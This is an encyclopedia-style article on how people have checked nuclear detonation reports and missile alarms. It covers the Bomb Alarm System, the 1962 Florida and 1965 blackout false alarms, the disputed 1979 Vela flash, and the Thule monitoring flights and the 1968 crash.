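# Human verification of reported nuclear detonations and missile alerts

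## What must be confirmed, and how little time there is

In nuclear warning, human verification means a person checks a report that a nuclear weapon has exploded or that missiles are on their way. The person may look at the reported site, compare the report with separate sources, or judge whether it makes sense. Since about 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have relied on electronic instruments for the first warning of an attack. They have also kept people between the instruments and the weapons because the instruments are sometimes wrong.

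In November 1965 a power failure blacked out the north-eastern United States. Several American command posts had a display map connected to the Bomb Alarm System, a network of optical sensors around likely targets. A green light meant a working sensor, yellow meant a sensor out of order or out of contact, and red meant the flash of a nuclear explosion. The blackout should have turned all the lights in the region yellow, but two, for different cities, turned red. Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, a list that draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan's research, attributes this to circuit errors. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert, but the military apparently did not.

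The alert was reasonable, because a real bomb would have produced roughly the same pattern of a red light surrounded by dead lines. According to Computers Are Bad's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022), an article in a technical newsletter, the system's computer searched for new yellow lights immediately after a red one, presumably because a sensor that had just gone silent had probably been blown up. The blackout therefore looked like confirmation of the false report.

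An officer looking at that map has to find out several things, including whether anything exploded (in 1965, nothing had) and, if so, whether it was nuclear. To help determine whether an explosion was nuclear, engineers built sensors that respond to the distinctive flash of a nuclear burst. A NORAD history from 1962 describes plans for a separate network, starting around Washington, with seismic and electromagnetic sensors as well as optical ones.

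Instruments help much less in telling an accident from an attack. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire near Thule, the American radar base in Greenland. The crew bailed out, and the empty bomber flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles offshore. The conventional explosive in its weapons went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Phillips points out that if there had been one, the bomb alarm at Thule would have shown red and the direct radio link would have gone dead. The only other link ran through the B-52. Every instrument would have been working correctly, but the natural conclusion, that someone had attacked the base, would have been false.

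Leaders also need to know whose weapon it was and whether more are coming. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, describes exercises in which leaders had to decide on retaliation knowing little more than a rough number of warheads and their approximate impact times and areas. They had at best a crude estimate of the country of origin. Yet the President's handbook of war options let him strike the Soviet Union and spare China, or the reverse. Planners also wanted to know whether one or a few impacts were accidental or the first of a salvo, and whether the attacker had aimed at forces, cities or the government.

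### Two kinds of report, two kinds of error

A *detonation report* is a message, from an instrument or a person, that a nuclear weapon has exploded at a given place. A *missile alarm* is an indication from sensors or computers that missiles are on their way. A detonation report comes too late to save whatever was there. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* lists this as a drawback of the Bomb Alarm System, but credits the system with helping leaders avoid launching missiles by mistake. A missile alarm leaves some time to act, but there is no damage yet for anyone to inspect.

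Either report can be a *false alarm*, meaning that no attack caused it. The opposite error is a *missed attack*, in which the instruments, or the people checking them, fail to detect a real attack in time.

Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed attacks, and vice versa. An infrared satellite detects heat from other sources as well as rocket motors, so engineers have to decide how closely a signal must resemble a missile before the system reports it. If *s* is the strength of the resemblance and *t* is the reporting threshold, the false-alarm rate is the probability that *s* exceeds *t* when there is no attack, P(*s* > *t* | no attack), and the miss rate is P(*s* < *t* | attack). Raising *t* lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. A better sensor can lower both, but with a given sensor, whoever sets the threshold is choosing which error to have more of.

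The over-the-horizon radar of the late 1960s, a chain of radio transmitters and receivers on either side of the Soviet Union and China, both missed launches and gave false reports. By Wainstein and colleagues' count, it missed 12 of 210 Soviet test launches in 1966 and 1967. In declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019), Lawrence Lynn, a White House analyst, said that half of the radar's initial reports were false.

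A person who checks alarms faces the same choice. An officer who demands more evidence before believing an alarm will pass on fewer false ones but take longer to believe a true one. The rule Americans call *dual phenomenology* involves this choice too. Under this rule, an attack should show up on two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. A fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other at the same moment, but a real attack that only one of them detects will not meet the requirement.

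The American designers tended to favour sensitivity and left people to evaluate the detections. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 conference calls in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, on top of 1,544 routine ones. Over 1979 and 1980, only four cases went up to the next level, which brings in the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None had ever reached the level that brings in the President.

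### Looking, comparing, judging

A person can check a report in three ways. *Looking* means having someone at or near the place say what is there, such as whether a base is still standing. This works very well for a detonation report but is nearly useless for a missile still in flight. *Comparing* means checking the report against a separate source, such as another type of sensor or a telephone call to another command post. *Judging plausibility* means asking whether the report resembles anything an enemy would do.

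Officers often use the last two together. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings, put random 2s into the missile counts NORAD sent to other command posts. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the crews decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, different command posts were getting different numbers, and the launches on the screen were implausible because they followed no sequence anyone would expect of an attack.

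### The clock

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast takes less time, sometimes much less. The flight time left when the warning arrives depends on the sensor. The table combines figures from Wainstein and colleagues and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

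| Source of warning | Operational | Time left before impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BMEWS, the northern radars in Greenland, Alaska and England | from 1960 | about 15 minutes |
| Coastal radars facing submarine-launched missiles | partly in the late 1960s, fully from 1971 | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Over-the-horizon radar | 1968 to 1974 | about 23 to 25 minutes (it detected a launch after 5 to 7) |
| Defense Support Program infrared satellites | from 1971 | 25 to 30 minutes |

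The people checking the warning don't get all of that time, because carrying out a launch order uses some of it. A 1975 RAND study in the National Security Archive's collection estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. If the satellites give 27 minutes of warning, about 20 remain to detect and assess the apparent attack, reach and brief the President, and make a decision.

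A study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas gave a longer total of fifteen minutes: four to decode and transmit the order, and eleven for the launch crews to receive, authenticate and execute it. That leaves about twelve minutes with satellite warning and none with only BMEWS. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, disputes the eleven minutes and says crews needed three at most, which would bring the total to seven, the same as RAND's.

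In 1961 Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, told a senator that even fifteen minutes was enough to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the President and send the order. He was confident that there would still be time to launch all the alert bombers, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas Ds. He was describing how quickly the system could work if nobody hesitated, which doesn't show how well anyone could check a doubtful report in that time.

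A 1972 Pentagon study found that missiles from Soviet submarines could reach every base for the airborne command posts within 13.8 minutes of launch. The aircraft were on fifteen-minute alert, so the missiles could arrive before they took off.

### Who gets the warning, and who may order what

The whole apparatus of sensors, links, command posts and procedures goes by the name of *nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3. In 1980 the American chain ran from satellites and radars, through computers and ground stations, to four command posts:

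- NORAD, in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, judged whether North America was under attack.
- Strategic Air Command (SAC), at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, ran the bombers and land-based missiles.
- The National Military Command Center (NMCC), in the Pentagon, convened the emergency conference calls.
- An alternate to the NMCC, at Fort Ritchie in Maryland, stood by in case the Pentagon was gone.

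All four received data directly from the satellites and from the newer coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. The northern radars reported only to NORAD, which passed on its results. A SAC officer could therefore check some of what NORAD sent him against data SAC received directly, but he had to rely on NORAD for what the northern radars detected.

Fairly junior staff could take the first steps after a warning. In June 1980 SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft on his own authority, and the NMCC's duty officer called the conferences. NORAD's commander was responsible for judging whether there was a threat. Hart and Goldwater wanted that judgement and the response handled by different people, since both would have to be made in the same few minutes of extreme pressure and required different kinds of thinking.

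The President alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Military advisers may counsel him, and must then transmit and carry out his order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command explains. When General John Hyten headed U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), he described his job as giving advice. STRATCOM dates from 1992, when the Pentagon deactivated Strategic Air Command (SAC), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on STRATCOM.

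The chain still has the same general shape. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) cites an estimate that NC3 comprises 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Missile-warning sensors and sensors that detect nuclear explosions now feed into a single attack assessment.

### Reversible and irreversible steps

How sure an officer has to be depends on what he is about to do. If SAC starts its bombers' engines and the alarm is false, the crews shut them down again, as they did twice in June 1980. Bombers already in the air can turn back. Wainstein and colleagues call this a unique advantage of bombers, because SAC could launch them on ambiguous evidence without committing to an attack. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, and as early as 1960 a planning board of the National Security Council doubted that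 American doctrine would permit launching missiles "solely on the basis of information received from a warning system".

So a commander can take reversible steps early to allow more time for verification. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's engine starts on this ground, and they seem right about the bombers, which had only minutes to escape. But Phillips describes how an adversary could detect the higher readiness and raise its own, which would seem to confirm the original false alarm. The steps can also continue after the reason for them has gone. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

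For missiles there are two policies to choose between. *Launch under attack* means firing after the sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. *Riding out an attack* means deciding on retaliation only after enemy warheads have exploded. (Many writers say "launch on warning" for the former. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, while SAC, by Blair's account, kept "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for some confirmation.)

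The evidence a verifier can have depends on when the leader would retaliate. A leader who rides out the attack can wait for detonation reports, but one who launches under attack has to decide on missile alarms alone. In 1970 a government panel warned that perhaps "no President could be sure" from such alarms that an attack was in progress. Phillips, in *No Launch on Warning*, proposes that the United States wait the few extra minutes for detonation reports, which would remove the risk of starting a war over a false alarm.

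The case against waiting is that the attack may be real and aimed at the missile silos. Harold Brown, later Secretary of Defense, argued around 1970 that being able to launch on unambiguous warning would make such an attack unattractive to Moscow. But according to a witness, McNamara told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive to retaliate.

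The Carter administration put launch under attack into the war plan in the late 1970s, despite doubts among some of its staff. One internal critique acknowledged that a President could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Reagan's directive on nuclear planning then made it policy not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, while leaving Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do.

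## Instruments that report a nuclear explosion

A government that absorbs an attack before responding has to know that a nuclear weapon has exploded, and the quickest good evidence is light. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice, first very briefly and then for much longer. American weapons scientists recorded this pattern during atmospheric tests with an optical sensor called a *bhangmeter*. The Air Force later had sensors installed on telegraph poles to detect the same pattern, and the United States later put bhangmeters on satellites.

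### The double flash

*Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion* (Barasch 1979), a review from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explains the flash using a 19-kiloton test in Nevada on 1 May 1952. Within a millionth of a second, the energy released heats the bomb's materials to about ten million degrees. They give off X-rays, which the surrounding air absorbs within a few metres, heating it to about a million degrees. This first fireball expands and drives a shock wave, a thin shell of highly compressed air, outward at great speed.

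The shell glows intensely, but visible light cannot pass through it, so an observer sees only its surface. The total light *P* depends on the brightness *B* of each square metre and on the surface area, which grows with the square of the radius *R*:

*P* ∝ *B* × *R*²

At first the area grows faster than the surface dims, so *P* rises. But the shell is sweeping up cold air, and soon the surface dims faster than the area grows, so *P* falls. In the Nevada test the fireball was about 50 metres across near the first peak and 200 metres across at the dimmest point. Its surface area had grown sixteenfold while its total light had fallen, so each square metre must have been emitting less than a sixteenth as much light as before.

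The second flash occurs because the shell becomes more transparent as it cools, letting light escape from the much hotter air inside. The total light output rises again until that air cools too.

| Stage of the 1952 test | Time after detonation | Fireball diameter | Where the light comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First peak | about 0.3 milliseconds | about 50 m | the surface of the shock wave |
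| Minimum | 12 milliseconds | 200 m | a dim shock wave, just starting to let light through |
| Second peak | about 130 milliseconds | about 355 m | the hot air inside |

The second peak lasted about 100 times as long as the first and carried about 99% of the radiated energy.

The design of the bomb makes almost no difference to this pattern, because the fireball soon contains so much air that its behavior depends mainly on the total energy released, the *yield*. So one type of sensor can look for the same pattern whoever built the weapon. A bigger explosion takes longer to reach the minimum and the second peak, so an analyst can estimate the yield from each of those two times. If the estimates disagree badly, there is reason to doubt that the flash was nuclear.

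Lightning is the most obvious thing that could be mistaken for a nuclear explosion. Barasch imagined an ordinary stroke followed by a rare, very powerful one called a "superbolt", which he generously assumed lasted a tenth of a second. Its peak power would be about 10¹⁰ watts. A one-kiloton explosion reaches about 4 × 10¹² watts, more than ten times the electrical generating capacity of the United States at the time. It radiates most of its light over half a second. Barasch knew of other light sources that matched either the power or the duration, but none that matched both, and he called the signature unmistakable. However, he compared explosions only with other sources on Earth and did not consider small objects drifting past a satellite's sensors.

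### The Bomb Alarm System

The Air Force leased the Bomb Alarm System from Western Union, the telegraph company, which had begun designing it in 1959. Each sensor was a white canister with a lens like a lighthouse's, which gathered light for the photocells behind it. Clarence Deibert, the engineer who led the design, explained in a company journal that the photocells would respond only to a short, fast pulse followed by a longer, slower one, according to Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms*.

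Engineers placed three sensors in a triangle within 11 miles of each city or base, far enough apart that if a bomb destroyed one, the other two should still register the flash. In normal conditions, each sensor sent a constant tone that kept its light on the map green. The signal travelled over commercial telephone or telegraph lines, through one of six control centres, to the command posts. When the photocells detected a double flash, the sensor sent two different tones in quick succession, and the light turned red.

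The sensor had time to do this because light covers 11 miles in about 60 microseconds, while a blast wave takes tens of seconds. A sensor much closer to the explosion had less time, which was one reason to have three sensors.

The constant tone let operators detect a cut wire. If a sensor had transmitted only when a bomb exploded, a cut wire would have looked the same as no explosion. With the constant tone, a cut wire stopped the signal and turned the light from green to yellow. Operators could tell such a fault from a strike because a strike sent the red signal first, even if the sensor or its line failed moments later.

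However, a yellow light did not rule out an explosion. An attacker could have cut the line first, or an earlier bomb could have destroyed a telephone exchange the sensor depended on. The operator would then have had to rely on the other two sensors in the triangle, if their lines took a different route. The system also ran on public electricity and later had repeated outages and false alarms.

Sources differ on when the system entered service. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force says it operated from 1961 to 1967, with the network complete in 1962, while NORAD counted it as operational only from 1 September 1962. Both dates make sense, because the Air Force started running a prototype in March 1960, accepted the system on 10 February 1961 and finished testing it in August 1962.

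The number of sites varies for a similar reason. The count was 97 in the continental United States in 1961 and 98 in 1962, and the radar bases at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska brought the totals to 99 and 100. NORAD also wanted sensors at the third radar base, in England, but recommended delaying a firm decision in the hope of leasing the lines for less. The museum includes the United Kingdom in the network, so the Air Force seems to have added that base later.

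The Pentagon wanted more information than these sensors could give, including the data it needed to predict fallout and estimate damage. In February 1962 the Air Force hired General Electric to build a prototype of the separate network around Washington. The prototype was to have four sensor sites, in Pennsylvania, Virginia, Maryland and West Virginia, and a processing centre at the Pennsylvania site. It was scheduled to be fully operational by the end of 1963. By then the Air Force had sent the plan for a national version back to its programme office and told the office to propose more modest alternatives.

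Both networks sent their reports to people. *Nuclear Bomb Alarm Systems*, an article in the journal *Electronics*, describes an Army laboratory's detector for underground installations that instead switched on protective equipment automatically when a nuclear weapon exploded nearby. It did not give the explosion's location or direction. Leaving out the operator was reasonable in this case because a false alarm would only have switched on that equipment. The detonation sensors in Perimeter, the later Soviet system for passing on launch orders, had a much more consequential role.

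### The Florida alarm of 28 October 1962

On the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, eight weeks after the full Bomb Alarm System entered service, NORAD had to find out whether a missile had hit Florida. Radars in New Jersey, Texas and Alabama were being used to detect launches from Cuba. The New Jersey and Texas radars normally tracked satellites, according to the encyclopedia article *Falling Leaves (radar network)*.

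Just before 9 a.m., operators at the radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, told the national command post that a nuclear attack was under way. According to Phillips, they also told NORAD by voice line to expect an impact 18 miles west of Tampa at 9:02. The radar had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. *Attack on Tampa*, a short account from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives the same time and cause.

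NORAD alerted its whole command. The mistake might have been exposed sooner if the radars that should have been able to check Moorestown's report had been operating, or if Moorestown had received the usual notice that a satellite was due. The facility that normally sent those notices did not send one because it had other work during the crisis.

After 9:02, the predicted time of impact, NORAD received a report that there had been no detonation, and the Moorestown operators explained what had gone wrong. Phillips does not say who reported that nothing had exploded, or how they knew. The report could have come from the Bomb Alarm System, if it had sensors near enough to the predicted point of impact, or from a telephone call to someone in Tampa.

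The same thing happened again at 5:26 that evening, when operators at the Laredo, Texas, radar, which had only just become operational, mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD could not tell that the warning came from Laredo and believed it came from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable. Moorestown did not correct the mistake. By the time NORAD's commander heard about the alarm, nobody had reported an impact, so the alarm was "given low credence".

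In both cases, the absence of a predicted explosion was strong evidence against the alarm. Waiting for that evidence carried little risk in the morning because the radar had predicted a single impact within minutes, and Moorestown's operators could have done little else in that time. If the radar had predicted hundreds of warheads on bomber bases, the United States could have lost, during the same wait, many of the aircraft it would have needed to retaliate. The check also depends on the warhead working. A missile with a dud warhead would have produced no flash, and an officer relying only on the absence of a flash would have dismissed a real attack.

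### The blackout of 9 November 1965

Three years later, the Bomb Alarm System itself gave a false report when two of its lights turned red during the north-eastern blackout. Phillips does not describe the circuit errors that caused this or say how anyone recognised the fault. The museum calls the alarm insensitive to lightning, sunlight and electrical surges. That may well have been true of the photocells, but a fault further along the circuit could turn a light red without any flash reaching them.

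The blackout also made two related pieces of evidence look independent. Suppose that on a normal day a false red light has probability *p* and a regional loss of contact has probability *q*. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both at once is *p* × *q*, which is tiny, so an officer who sees both has good reason to worry. If one power failure can cause both, the chance is much closer to *q*, and the dead lines around the two red lights add little to the evidence for an attack.

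An officer who suspected this could have checked BMEWS, the northern missile-warning radars, which did not depend on the same power supply. NORAD passed the radars' results to the other military command posts, but Wainstein and colleagues do not name the Office of Emergency Planning among the main users. This may be why only that office went on full alert. BMEWS could not have ruled out missiles from a submarine off the coast, however. A call to each of the two cities would have been better evidence, if the telephones still worked.

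### Vela and the flash of 22 September 1979

Satellites could watch much more of the world than ground sensors, which covered only the places where they were installed. Between 1963 and 1970, the United States launched the Vela satellites to look for nuclear tests that broke the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. According to Multiwavelength Astronomy's *Vela Satellites*, the first ones detected the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons from an explosion. The later ones also carried bhangmeters. The museum says that satellites and better communications had made the Bomb Alarm System unnecessary by the late 1960s.

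By 1979 some Defense Support Program satellites, which watched for missile launches in infrared, also had bhangmeters, so the same satellite could detect both a launch and an explosion.

At 00:53 GMT on 22 September 1979, both bhangmeters on the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash from somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The light dimmed to its minimum after 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53. Both times are less than half those of the 19-kiloton Nevada test, so if this was a nuclear explosion, it was a smaller one. Many writers have suspected a secret Israeli test, possibly with South African help.

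No other satellite confirmed the flash. Two other working Velas did not record it, and neither did two Defense Support Program satellites whose view partly overlapped with Vela 6911's. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a 2017 reanalysis by Wright and De Geer, says this is not a serious objection to the flash having been a nuclear explosion, because the explosion could have been outside the other satellites' view or thick cloud could have weakened its light.

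In October 1979 the President's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed eight scientists to assess the evidence, with Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as chairman. Their main doubt came from comparing the two bhangmeters. One was more sensitive, so the readings were never equal, but the relation between them should have stayed the same. If a reading of 20 on the first went with 10 on the second early in the flash, it should have done so later too. The readings followed the usual relation during the first pulse but not during the second. Two sensors about 30 centimetres apart have practically the same view of a distant explosion, but not of something a few metres away.

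The panel therefore suspected that the signal came from something close to the satellite. It suggested that a small meteoroid had hit Vela 6911 and knocked off debris, which drifted past the sensors and reflected sunlight into them. In May 1980 it reported that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear explosion", though it could not calculate how likely a nuclear explosion was.

Barasch's argument about power does not rule this out, because a nearby object can look bright while giving off very little light. The second peak measured about 10⁻⁸ watts per square centimetre at the satellite, which was about 110,000 km above the ocean. To produce that reading, a source shining equally in all directions would have to emit about 1.5 × 10¹³ watts at that distance, but only about 0.005 watts if it were two metres from the sensor.

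Wright and De Geer have several objections to the panel's reasoning. The panel compared the 1979 readings with those from 12 earlier nuclear explosions and said it had never seen such a mismatch. But the earlier curves stopped where the sensors' background reading began to drift, typically after about 100 milliseconds. Readings from a French test in July 1974 also diverged after about 100 milliseconds. The mismatch was therefore not new, though in 1979 it started earlier.

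There was also no recent explosion recorded in full by both sensors to compare with. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault on Vela 6911 erased the second half of every recording of a nuclear test, the part in dispute. The satellite detected one confirmed explosion after the fault cleared, but it was too weak to trigger the less sensitive bhangmeter. Tests with lasers and an on-board light source suggested that both sensors were working normally, but neither test reproduced the long second pulse of a real explosion.

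The meteoroid explanation also has problems. One group of analysts found that a single fragment could reproduce the readings if it was about a millimetre across, started about two metres from the satellite, moved at one metre per second and had exactly the right spin and surface. They called this "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason". The panel then proposed a cloud of fragments, but nobody published a model of how this would work. Wright and De Geer point out that only six of the satellite's 24 solar panels were next to the face with the bhangmeters. Even if a meteoroid hit one of those six, most of the debris would fly off at right angles to the panel and away from the sensors' view.

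One of Wright and De Geer's statistical arguments is weaker. The Velas had recorded unexplained signals that analysts called the "zoo". In a sample of 83, about 39 were no brighter than the range Wright and De Geer chose around the 1979 flash, and three lasted more than 100 milliseconds. If brightness and duration are independent, the chance that a zoo signal has both properties is 39/83 × 3/83, or about 0.017. Wright and De Geer conclude that such a signal should occur once in 5,000. But 0.017 is already the chance for each signal, so it should occur about once in 59, which isn't very rare.

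The flash differed from the zoo signals in two ways that matter much more than the probability calculation. No zoo signal had a first peak resembling a nuclear explosion's, and none produced the double pulse on both sensors with timings that implied the same yield.

Wright and De Geer think the flash was a nuclear explosion, but their explanation also requires something odd, an abnormal or early drift in the background reading on an ageing satellite. Tests after the event showed similar behaviour. Their explanation seems better because it needs one fault of a kind that engineers had observed, whereas the debris cloud explanation has only been outlined. But the light readings alone don't settle the matter, and Wright and De Geer looked for separate evidence in a companion paper on radioactive traces and underwater sound.

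The Ruina panel had about seven months to examine one flash, and scientists were still disputing what caused it decades later. The United States did not have to decide quickly whether to launch weapons, because a single explosion over a remote ocean would not have threatened its forces. Officers who received the same ambiguous signal from over a missile base would have had much less time to assess it.

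### Detection from GPS satellites

Since 1980 the United States has put bhangmeters on its GPS satellites, so a report is less likely to depend on a single satellite, as it did in 1979. A GPS receiver needs signals from four satellites at once to work out its position, so several are normally above the horizon anywhere on Earth. More than one should have a view of an explosion, and an analyst can check whether they recorded the same flash. Debris beside one satellite would not produce a matching signal on another. Thick cloud could still weaken the light reaching all of them.

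The results now go into the single attack assessment that the Congressional Research Service describes, instead of to a separate map of coloured lights. An officer can therefore compare a predicted impact with a reported explosion, as NORAD did in 1962, but the sensors now also cover places that never had bomb alarms.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works in practice. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, an article on nuclear attack warning, criticises what it calls the "outmoded reflex" of classifying anything to do with detecting nuclear explosions. It also accuses the government of complacency in training operators and argues that operators should train for a real surprise attack.

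## Crews and observers who looked for themselves

At 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, a signal at SAC headquarters in Nebraska indicated a problem with the BMEWS radars. The officers on duty tried to call NORAD in Colorado, but those lines were dead too. No instrument had reported an explosion or a missile. The officers had to work out why they had lost contact, and someone near the radars could help by telling them whether the radars were still there.

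### The lost lines

Fryklund (1962) first made the alarm public four months later in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a report for the *Washington Star*. He dated the alarm only to late autumn, but his other details match.

An attack was plausible because destroying the radars would have been a logical first move. But American intelligence had found no Soviet preparations for a strike, even though the Berlin crisis was at its height. An equipment fault also seemed unlikely because SAC had duplicate and even triplicate circuits, which in theory could not all fail at once.

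General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered all his alert bombers to the runways but did not let them take off. The lines came back after just over four minutes, and it was soon clear that the radars were unharmed. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after Power's order, half of SAC's bomber force was ready to go.

Phillips, who follows Sagan's book where accounts differ, writes that SAC made radio contact with a B-52 circling near Thule, and that its crew called the radar stations and reported that no attack had taken place. Fryklund leaves this out, but the omission is weak evidence against it because the Air Force kept its monitoring flights at Thule secret. Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, a set of research notes for a magazine article, also says SAC checked by short-wave radio but does not mention a bomber. Phillips and Chiles may be describing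 the same call. Nobody gives a time for the crew's report, so it may have arrived after the lines came back.

The claim in a Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung timeline that only the bomber's contact with a radar site averted a response seems too strong. Power had kept his bombers on the ground, and Fryklund says they would have turned back after take-off unless SAC sent a further order. That would have left at least two hours to check the alarm.

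A former technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base in New York later gave Phillips a more alarming account. He said the order first reached Plattsburgh as an "Alpha" alert, which meant bombers should fly straight to their targets without waiting for another order. He said a correction then changed it to "Cocoa", which kept them on the runway. Phillips cites no document for this account, which conflicts with Fryklund's description of the safeguards.

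### One relay station in Colorado

The lines from the radars ran separately for most of their length. The Air Force's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, by Ray, describes two routes from Thule. One used an undersea cable to Newfoundland and then microwave relays through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, where commercial circuits took over. The radars at Clear, Alaska, also had two routes, one through Alberta and Montana and the other through California.

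All four routes ended in Colorado Springs, where NORAD's equipment processed the data and sent it on to SAC, along with a signal showing whether each radar site was working. If the link between Colorado and Nebraska broke, SAC would lose contact with NORAD and both radar sites at the same moment, no matter how many routes led into Colorado.

SAC had several lines on that link too, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado. The accounts all trace the failure to that station but disagree about what broke. Phillips says a motor overheated, Chiles blames a technician's error, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung blames an AT&T switch. Officials told Fryklund that it was apparently a design mistake and that the lines no longer met at any point, but they would not reveal the exact cause.

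It is less clear what NORAD could see. If the fault affected only the link to Nebraska, NORAD's officers still had their radar data and could have ruled out an attack on the radars, but they had no working line on which to tell SAC. Chiles says the data from Thule also stopped reaching NORAD, in which case neither headquarters knew. (Phillips counts the English radars among those SAC lost, but by Ray's dates they did not start work until September 1963.)

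SAC also had a recent reason to suspect sabotage. In May 1961, a group calling itself the American Republican Army had dynamited three microwave towers in the western United States and interrupted SAC's alert network. Most analysts expected a Soviet first strike to begin with sabotage, and Chiles suggests the attack may have added to SAC's concern in November.

### Had the monitoring flights begun?

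The story of the B-52 crew is credible only if a bomber was near Thule that night. SAC later kept one there to watch the base, on a mission called Hard Head, but the evidence for when the mission started is thin. Today I Found Out's *Fire, Ice, and Plutonium* (2025), an article on a popular history site, gives August 1961. The University of Toronto's *Hard Head (19620126-19650128)* (1962), an archive entry for a file of official papers, records flights to watch the Thule radars between April and September 1962. The file begins in January 1962, two months after the alarm.

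Ray's history mentions neither the flights nor the November outage. The outage certainly happened, so the omission of the flights is not much evidence that they had not begun. Phillips's version is more credible than an ordinary retelling because it probably comes from Sagan, whose book cites original sources throughout.

The bomber could also have been there for another reason. Kristensen (2004), in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, dates the start of Chrome Dome to July 1961. Under this programme, SAC kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground, and it sent at least two flights a day over Greenland. SAC was therefore quite likely able to reach a bomber near Thule in November 1961, whether or not that crew was already assigned to watch the base.

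### What a Hard Head crew could establish

If the link between Thule and NORAD failed, the bomber's crew had to determine whether the Soviet Union had hit the base or equipment had broken down, according to Air Force Times' *The last flight of Hobo 28*. The bomber flew a holding pattern similar to a figure of eight at 35,000 feet. SAC later renamed the mission Butter Knife.

Tankers from Alaska refuelled the bomber in the air. If the bomber had to leave early, the tanker's crew took over the watch until the next B-52 arrived. Some of them found this extremely boring.

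The crew could not always see much, because the sun does not rise at Thule in late November and cloud can hide the base at any time of year. A crew could hardly have missed a nuclear explosion, but they might not have seen damage from a small conventional bomb more than six miles below. According to Phillips, the crew in 1961 learned the base's condition by radio.

SAC could also learn more from a radio call than from a visual check. Someone at the radar station could say that it was undamaged and whether it had detected any missiles. In that case, the bomber took the place of the broken line.

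If the crew reported that Thule was intact, SAC could rule out the most worrying explanation for losing contact with it. But the crew could not see Colorado Springs or the Alaskan radars, or detect a missile launched from a submarine off the American coast. They could not rule out sabotage along the lines either.

A report that Thule was gone would have ruled out a simple line fault, but it would not have established who or what had destroyed the base. If the bomber failed to answer, SAC would have known even less, because an enemy might have shot it down, its radio might have failed, or it might have crashed.

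The bomber also carried nuclear weapons and the documents its crew needed to strike the Soviet Union, though watching Thule required neither. SAC had added the observation task to a bomber already flying for another purpose, which avoided the need for a separate aircraft but put several thermonuclear bombs close to the base.

### The crash of 21 January 1968

The B-52 that caught fire and crashed near Thule in 1968 was on this monitoring mission. Major Alfred D'Amario, one of its pilots, saw the impact from his parachute. He described an orange fireball and then an intensely bright white light as the conventional explosives in all four bombs detonated. The blast pushed his parachute and life raft sideways. Six of the seven crew survived.

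Sagan devotes a chapter of *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to this accident. He argues that if a weapon on the bomber had exploded in the crash, a safeguard against false alarms could have produced a convincing false alarm.

The table shows what headquarters could expect from its three connections with Thule in different situations. It extends Phillips's account of the accident.

| What happened | Direct radio link | Bomb alarm | Link through the bomber |
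| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The direct link breaks down | dead | green | working; the base is intact |
| An enemy destroys the base but not the bomber | dead | red | working; the base is gone |
| The bomber crashes without a nuclear explosion, as in 1968 | working | green | dead |
| The bomber crashes and a nuclear explosion destroys the base | dead | red | dead |
| An enemy destroys both the base and the bomber | dead | red | dead |

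The last two rows are identical, so an officer could not have told the accident from the attack even if all these connections had worked as intended. The bomber was useful against a communications fault, but it added a way for all three to mislead at the same time.

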